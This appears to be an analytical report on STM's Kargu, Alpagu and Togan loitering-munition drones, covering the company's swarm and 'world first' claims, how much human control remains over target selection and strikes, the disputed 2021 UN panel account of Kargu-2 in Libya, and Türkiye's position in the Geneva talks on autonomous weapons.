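There is no public evidence that Alpagu has flown in a swarm. It took part in the 2023 exercise in Kars, where STM says it destroyed its targets, but STM reports this separately from the swarm of six Kargu drones. Alpagu's mesh network would be a useful basis for a swarm, but STM claims only that multiple Alpagu can be controlled at the same time and given separate missions.

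TurDef describes an Alpagu swarm as a possible next step after Polatlı and notes that soldiers could launch Alpagus in large numbers far more quickly because the drones launch from tubes. This is a sensible reason to build such a swarm, but STM has not announced one.

STM is less clear about whether Togan can already operate in a swarm with Kargu. On its swarm technology page, the company says its system "is capable of executing both homogeneous and heterogeneous swarm operations", meaning swarms of one type of drone or of several, and gives Togan with Kargu as an example of a heterogeneous swarm. In the next sentence, it says it is "currently working on" two such concepts: Kargu with different warheads, and joint missions by Togan and Kargu.

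Most likely, the software can accept different types of drone, but STM has not finished working out and testing how they should operate together. STM's brochure *SÜRÜ İHA SİSTEMLERİ* lists route planning by type of drone, which a mixed swarm would need because Togan and Kargu have different jobs. The 2025 video showed the concept with different warheads. STM has published no account of a Togan and Kargu flying as one swarm that gives a date, a place and a result, so outsiders cannot yet check the claim that they can.

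KERKES, STM's satellite-free navigation system, is often too expensive for a loitering munition, so STM is working on a swarm in which a scout drone with satellite-free navigation flies alongside the munitions and helps them navigate. STM doesn't name the scout, but Togan already has KERKES and the same 10 km range as Kargu.

The drawback is that the munitions would depend on the scout. If an enemy shot it down while jamming satellite signals, the munitions could all lose their way. STM chose distributed control to avoid this kind of failure. A second scout would reduce the risk at extra cost. STM has not explained how the scout would pass on its position or what the munitions would do without it.

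Auterion (2025), an American-based drone software firm, has already reported demonstrating a different kind of mixed swarm in Munich, in which eight short-range munitions and two fixed-wing drones worked together under human operators. Both this claim and STM's come from the companies themselves.

### The claims to be first

In January 2026 STM claimed to have carried out Türkiye's first test of a drone swarm with live ammunition. The claim is plausible, since HAVELSAN announced its own swarm demonstration three days later and Baykar held its K2 swarm trials, with five aircraft, in March (Jennings, 2026, *Türkiye debuts K2 Kamikaze OWA UAV*). Some uncertainty remains because STM gave the date of its announcement but not of the test. STM did not claim a world first at this point, and said that a limited number of other countries had similar abilities.

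By May, STM was making a stronger claim about the same Polatlı test. Two days before the EFES attack, STM (2026) described it as "a world-first in live-fire swarm operations" but gave no new evidence.

An American test makes this hard to accept. On 8 January 2026, at Camp Blanding in Florida, US troops launched four small drones, some carrying plastic explosives, at a column of inflatable tanks. DefenseScoop's *U.S. military says it conducted the first kinetic drone swarm* (2026) reports that a lead drone guided the other three and a single operator commanded the attack. US officials called it the first such swarm on American soil. Auterion (2026), which supplied the swarm software, called it a "global first" and said three armed drones had struck three separate targets.

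STM's swarm was five times as large and, according to the company, had no leader, so STM could reasonably claim to have gone further than the Americans. But it could claim the first live-fire swarm of any kind only if the Polatlı test took place before 8 January, and STM has not said that it did.

Older examples are less of a problem for STM than they seem. Defense One's *Israel’s Drone Swarm Over Gaza Should Worry Everyone* (2021) reported that Israel used a true drone swarm in combat in May 2021, which rules out any claim to the first swarm in war. But the Israeli swarm helped identify targets, according to an account quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Drone swarms are coming to the Middle East*, which is different from a group of drones diving at targets with warheads.

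The Polatlı test was new in combining a swarm of 20 drones with live warheads. China had tested a swarm of loitering munitions, launched from a truck and from helicopters, in September 2020, according to The War Zone's *China Conducts Test Of Massive Suicide Drone Swarm Launched From A Box*, but the attack in the footage was simulated, as Tate reported in *China likely to deploy new multiple UAV launcher in near future*. The Chinese company behind that test had already flown a larger swarm of nearly 120 small drones in 2017.

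After EFES, STM made a narrower claim. Its Turkish announcement, *Dünya Savunma Tarihinde Bir İlk!* (2026), described the attack as the first live-ammunition swarm operation by small, low-flying drones during a military exercise, and Güleryüz added "at this scale". By October, the statement that Bulut Kartal reported described it as a first in an international exercise.

With all these conditions, the claim may well be true, and none of the earlier tests clearly contradicts it. But it is much narrower than STM's headline, which claimed a "first in world defence history". STM had already attacked with 20 armed Kargu at Polatlı, so the new elements at EFES were that the attack took place at night and during an exercise with foreign guests. STM also said that "global military literature" had recorded the event as a first, but it named no publication.

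## Target recognition and the decision to strike

STM says that an operator controls every attack by Alpagu. Yet when 20 Kargu struck their targets at the EFES-2026 exercise, general manager Özgür Güleryüz called it "the fully autonomous destruction of targets". Whether the two statements conflict depends on which part of an attack "autonomous" refers to. There are four:

- Navigating: flying to the area, holding formation and avoiding collisions.
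- Detecting and classifying: finding objects in camera images and assigning them to classes such as person or vehicle.
- Choosing a target: deciding which of those objects to attack.
- Authorising the attack: giving the order to strike.

The argument about autonomous weapons is mainly about target recognition and the decision to strike. Few people object to autonomous navigation, which civilian drones have long used.

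### STM's account of the operator's role

STM divides the work differently in three of its current texts.

| | Alpagu page | Swarm page | EFES announcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigating | "Fully autonomous" | Drones fly in formation | Autonomous |
| Detecting and classifying | Under operator control | Software detects objects and alerts the user | Autonomous |
| Choosing a target | Under operator control | Final choice not stated | Drones rank targets and share out tasks |
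| Authorising the attack | Operator | Not stated | Not stated |

On its Alpagu page, STM gives the operator the largest role. It describes detection as "entirely under operator control" but also advertises deep-learning software for use against fixed and moving targets. These claims can both be true if the software marks objects on the screen and the operator decides what to do about them.

On the swarm page, STM says that the software alerts the user to "potential threats", but doesn't explain how the software determines whether a vehicle it finds in an image is a threat. In the EFES announcement, STM says that the drones "execute coordinated swarm attacks autonomously". It also says that they took off under the control of a single operator, but doesn't say what the operator did after that. STM uses the phrase "man in the loop" for Alpagu elsewhere, but not in either of these texts.

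The products account for part of the difference. An Alpagu operator can watch one aircraft's camera, while STM built the swarm software so that one person would not have to watch 20 cameras.

Kargu may also have more than one mode. *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability* (Bode and Watts, 2023), a study of how people control such weapons, found that STM used to advertise Kargu-2, the updated version, with "both autonomous and manual modes". STM has since dropped that description, but this does not prove that it removed the autonomous mode.

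Loose wording probably explains much of the rest. In January 2026 STM said that the swarm at Polatlı had attacked on one operator's command, and nothing suggests that the company had removed the operator by May. Most likely, a person gave the order and software did nearly everything else.

The timing of the operator's order therefore matters. A useful test comes from a 2021 statement by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), reprinted in Rešlová's teaching case for law students, *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*. It describes autonomous weapons as those that, once activated, select targets and apply force to them without human intervention. The user does not choose the specific target or the exact time and place of the attack.

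The swarm falls within this definition if the operator orders the attack and the drones then find their own targets, but not if the operator looks at the three targets before giving the order. STM's account of Polatlı, in which the drones divided among three targets and attacked on command, suggests that the operator looked at the targets first. But STM has not said what the operator saw, how long they had to check it, or whether they could have rejected one target and kept the other two.

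### What target recognition can establish

In 2021 STM's chief executive said that the company's AI could tell apart "humans, animals, vehicles, etc." These are classes of object, but the law of armed conflict uses different categories. It allows attacks on enemy fighters, but not on civilians unless they are taking a direct part in the fighting, and not on fighters who have surrendered or whose wounds have put them out of action. A detector labels a rifleman, a farmer and a wounded soldier all as "person", and it may label both a military ambulance and an ammunition truck as "vehicle".

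Telling soldiers from civilians by their uniforms or weapons would help, but it wouldn't be enough to determine whether a strike is lawful. A retreating soldier is normally still a lawful target but a surrendering one is not, and the difference may be a gesture that the camera doesn't capture. Even when the target is lawful, the attacker has to weigh the expected harm to nearby civilians against the military gain, and that judgment depends on facts outside the image.

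Older autonomous weapons such as the Harpy avoid some of this difficulty because they hunt for radars, which civilians rarely have. The security analyst Zachary Kallenborn points out in a Verge article that Rešlová reprints that a child walking down the street isn't carrying a powerful radar, but that AI working from camera images might mistake the child for a soldier.

When real targets are rare, a larger share of a detector's alerts are false. In a hypothetical example, a swarm searches an area containing 10 military vehicles and 190 civilian ones. Its detector catches 95% of the military vehicles and wrongly flags 5% of the civilian ones. On average, it will produce 9.5 correct alerts and 9.5 false ones, so half of its alerts will be wrong. The maker could still truthfully advertise 95% accuracy, because the detector classifies an average of 190 of the 200 vehicles correctly.

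If 100 of the 200 vehicles were military, the same detector would produce 95 correct alerts and five false ones, so one alert in 20 would be wrong. To match that error rate in the first area, it would have to wrongly flag about 0.26% of the civilian vehicles instead of 5%.

A firing range is like the second case, or even easier, because most of the objects on it are targets. An operator who trains there may learn to trust the alerts too much. In the first area, the operator would need to check all 19 alerts one by one, but with a single command for a simultaneous attack, a hurried operator could be tempted to approve them as a batch.

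STM has not published the figures needed to do this calculation for its own software. Its Alpagu and swarm pages give no detection rate, false-alarm rate or test conditions. Bode and Watts looked for technical specifications of Kargu-2's "Automatic Target Recognition System" and concluded that nobody appeared to have documented them.

Press reports in 2020 also credited Kargu-2 with facial recognition. That would be much harder than telling a person from a vehicle, and there are no published results for it either.

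The 2021 test of Alpagu in Aksaray demonstrated tracking but not target recognition. Tracking software follows whatever object an operator marks, whether a truck or a rock, from one image to the next without having to identify it.

### The Libya dispute

The best-known claim that an autonomous weapon has attacked people concerns Kargu-2. It comes from one paragraph of the 548-page *Final report of the Panel of Experts on Libya* (2021). The UN panel was investigating breaches of the arms embargo on Libya, where Türkiye was supporting the Government of National Accord against Khalifa Haftar's forces.

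The government announced an offensive on 27 March 2020. The panel wrote that armed drones or "lethal autonomous weapons systems", such as Kargu-2, then "hunted down and remotely engaged" Haftar's supply convoys and retreating troops. It said the autonomous weapons were programmed to attack "without requiring data connectivity" with an operator, which it called a true "fire, forget and find" capability.

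The panel gave little evidence for this. One footnote lists the sources for the whole section on how the war developed: confidential military sources, reports from the UN mission in Libya, two think-tank publications, social media commentary and the panel's own analysis. The footnote doesn't link any of them to the sentence about programming. The annex on Kargu-2 is a one-page infographic.

Elsewhere the panel held Türkiye responsible for transferring Kargu-2 to Libya in breach of the embargo, and dated its identification of the weapon to 27 May 2020. These findings are evidence that the drone was in Libya, but they do not show how anyone used it.

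The paragraph also gives no date or place for a Kargu-2 attack and contains no statement that the drone killed anyone. Its use of "or" leaves unclear which type of aircraft carried out which attack. Bode and Watts date the attacks to March 2020, but the panel gives 27 March only as the start of the offensive and places the pursuit later.

The Verge reported that Haftar's forces "suffered significant casualties" from the drones. In the panel's text, those words refer to Haftar's Pantsir air defence systems.

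A drone can attack without a data link and without choosing its own target, by flying to coordinates that a person has entered and exploding there. STM advertised this function in a 2018 video as "fire-and-forget through entry of the target coordinates". The panel's word "find" implies that the drone searches for its own target, which is the part of the claim with the least support.

STM denied the claim in 2021. Its chief executive said the drone could not select a target and attack "unless an operator pushes the button", and a spokesperson later called the panel's information speculative and unverified.

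İsmail Demir, then head of SSB, also denied it, but according to TurDef's *Demir Denies UN Report*, he conceded, "Technologically, we can put this capability on the field." He insisted that Turkish forces never engage a target unless they are "100%" sure of it and that their procedure for giving the final order is clear.

The two denials are not entirely consistent. STM said that the drone was incapable of a fully autonomous attack, while Demir said that the capability was within reach and that Turkish forces chose not to use it. He may have meant that Türkiye could develop it, not that Kargu already had it. He also said that people control the flight to the target, which STM describes as autonomous. Demir was speaking about the Turkish armed forces, whereas the panel was describing a campaign by a Libyan government's forces, so a Turkish rule about final orders may not have bound everyone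 who had the drones.

Outside analysts mostly avoided a firm conclusion. Kallenborn thought the panel heavily implied that AI had picked the targets. Jack McDonald, a war studies lecturer at King's College London, thought it sensible to say that Kargu-2 could work autonomously but added that "we don't necessarily know if it was". He also noted that the fighting involved missiles and howitzers, so it is hard to know which weapon caused which casualties.

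UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, reached a similar view in *Libya's UAV Strike Should Galvanize Efforts to Do Something About Autonomous Weapons*, finding it impossible to say whether the attack had crossed the threshold of autonomous warfare. If the drones merely locked on to targets and tracked them, they were closer to heat-seeking missiles. UNIDIR thought they could probably tell people from cars and buildings, but could not set priorities or make legal judgements. It warned that a contractor's boasts about AI deserve about as little trust as an operator's denials, and that an autonomous drone looks the same from the ground as a manually controlled one.

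The panel's report is reasonable evidence that Kargu-2 reached Libya, but weak evidence that it attacked anyone autonomously. The denials are also weak evidence, because STM wanted to sell the drone and the panel had accused Türkiye of breaking an embargo.

### Bode and Watts on human control

Besides the Libya case, Bode and Watts examined two others, the 2020 war over Nagorno-Karabakh and the war in Ukraine. They also compiled a list of 24 loitering munitions, published separately as *Automation and Autonomy in Loitering Munitions Catalogue (v.1)* (Watts and Bode 2023). It includes Kargu-2 and lists Alpagu among the anti-personnel weapons, but leaves out Togan, which is not a loitering munition.

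Watts and Bode's entry on Alpagu draws mainly on STM's brochures and trade reports. It records that the drone keeps a man in the loop and has a function for calling off an attack. It also lists Alpagu as already in service with Turkish forces in April 2023, two and a half years before STM announced this. Watts and Bode warn that their entries are indicative, that they have not seen any of the weapons in use, and that they cannot tell whether armed forces have fielded the autonomous functions. In the main study they report finding references to AI for only two of the munitions, Kargu-2 and the Russian Lancet-3, although their Alpagu entry quotes STM's claim about deep learning.

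Bode and Watts found that STM changed how it described Kargu-2 after the UN report became news. STM had previously called it an autonomous attack drone. In July 2021 the company said that human operators had complete control of every mission, "limiting the platform's autonomy to navigational purposes only". Bode and Watts think that the drone itself had probably not changed, and that the publicity had made "autonomous" an awkward word to use in selling it.

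By 2026 STM was again using the term "fully autonomous". It now says that Kargu drones detect, classify and rank targets by themselves, which goes well beyond navigation. Some of this reflects new software, since the swarm functions came later. But the term's return supports Bode and Watts's suspicion that market demand shapes STM's descriptions at least as much as the engineering does.

Bode and Watts argue more broadly that having a person in the loop is not enough. Makers of most loitering munitions say that an operator authorises each strike, watches through a data link and can call off the attack. Bode and Watts accept that such weapons are hard to class as fully autonomous, but argue that when sensors and software find the target, the operator may have too little information or time to judge it, and human control can become "more nominal than meaningful". They want states to require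 a direct human assessment of each target in real time and to prohibit machine learning in the targeting functions of these weapons.

STM would answer that its software frees the operator to concentrate on the important decisions. This is plausible when the swarm produces three alerts and the operator has a minute for each, but much less plausible with 19 alerts and a few seconds. STM's published accounts of its tests don't show which is closer to real use, and Bode and Watts don't have the data either. Their case is stronger as a warning than as a measurement, and they acknowledge that the lack of public information limits what they can conclude about the quality of human control.

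### Türkiye's position in the Geneva talks

States have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons with excessive or indiscriminate effects. Its parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. In a working paper for the parties' annual meeting, Türkiye (2024) called the convention "a cornerstone" of humanitarian law.

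Türkiye supports human control in general terms. It told the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee in 2025 that "meaningful human control", ethical safeguards and international law should guide military uses of AI. In written views on military AI that year, it backed work on standards for the responsible use of autonomous weapons and listed human oversight and accountability among the challenges.

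Türkiye's position on the details is looser. It joined the consensus on a text but put its own reading on record, according to a United Nations transcript, apparently from the September 2026 session of the expert group on autonomous weapons. It said that references to control and human judgement create no legal standard beyond existing humanitarian law and should not be read as requiring "constant direct human control". It also understood the text to allow autonomous functions within mission limits that a person has approved beforehand, "including for self-protection and navigation".

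Self-protection and navigation are the milder examples, but "including" allows for others. On a broad reading, an operator could approve an area, a period and a type of target, and the drones could do the rest. Türkiye didn't say it wants to use weapons this way, but its legal position would permit more than STM says Alpagu does, and much more than Bode and Watts would allow.

### What the November 2026 decision could change

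The convention's parties met in November 2026 to decide whether to negotiate binding rules. Løvold (2026), who wants a treaty, followed the drafting closely in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*. Early in the week, a clear majority backed a proposal to negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028. Russia would not accept the word "negotiate", and by half past three on the final night "elaborate" had replaced it. A reference to "prohibitions and restrictions" was also gone.

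The parties agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", but did not settle whether it will be binding. Ziegler (2026), in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, likewise reports that the 128 parties could not agree on a mandate to negotiate a binding ban. Løvold doesn't mention what Türkiye did at the conference.

For now, the decision places no new duty on STM or the Turkish forces. Türkiye, Russia and the United States can each block any text they oppose, so this process is unlikely to produce strict rules soon.

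If the parties did agree on binding rules, the effect on Kargu would depend heavily on their content. The ICRC wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people and to restrict the targets, duration and area of use of all others. STM used anti-personnel warheads in all three of its live-fire swarm attacks, and the October scenario was an attack on infantry. The ICRC's proposal would allow such an attack only if a person had chosen the targets, while under Türkiye's reading of the September text, approving the mission limits in advance might be enough.

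Such rules could affect STM's exports even if Türkiye did not adopt them. The European country that has ordered Kargu and Alpagu might accept a stricter standard and then need proof that its drones met it. Watching an attack would not prove this, for the reason UNIDIR gave. A record of what the operator saw and approved before each strike would be better evidence, and STM could publish one from its own tests without waiting for a treaty.
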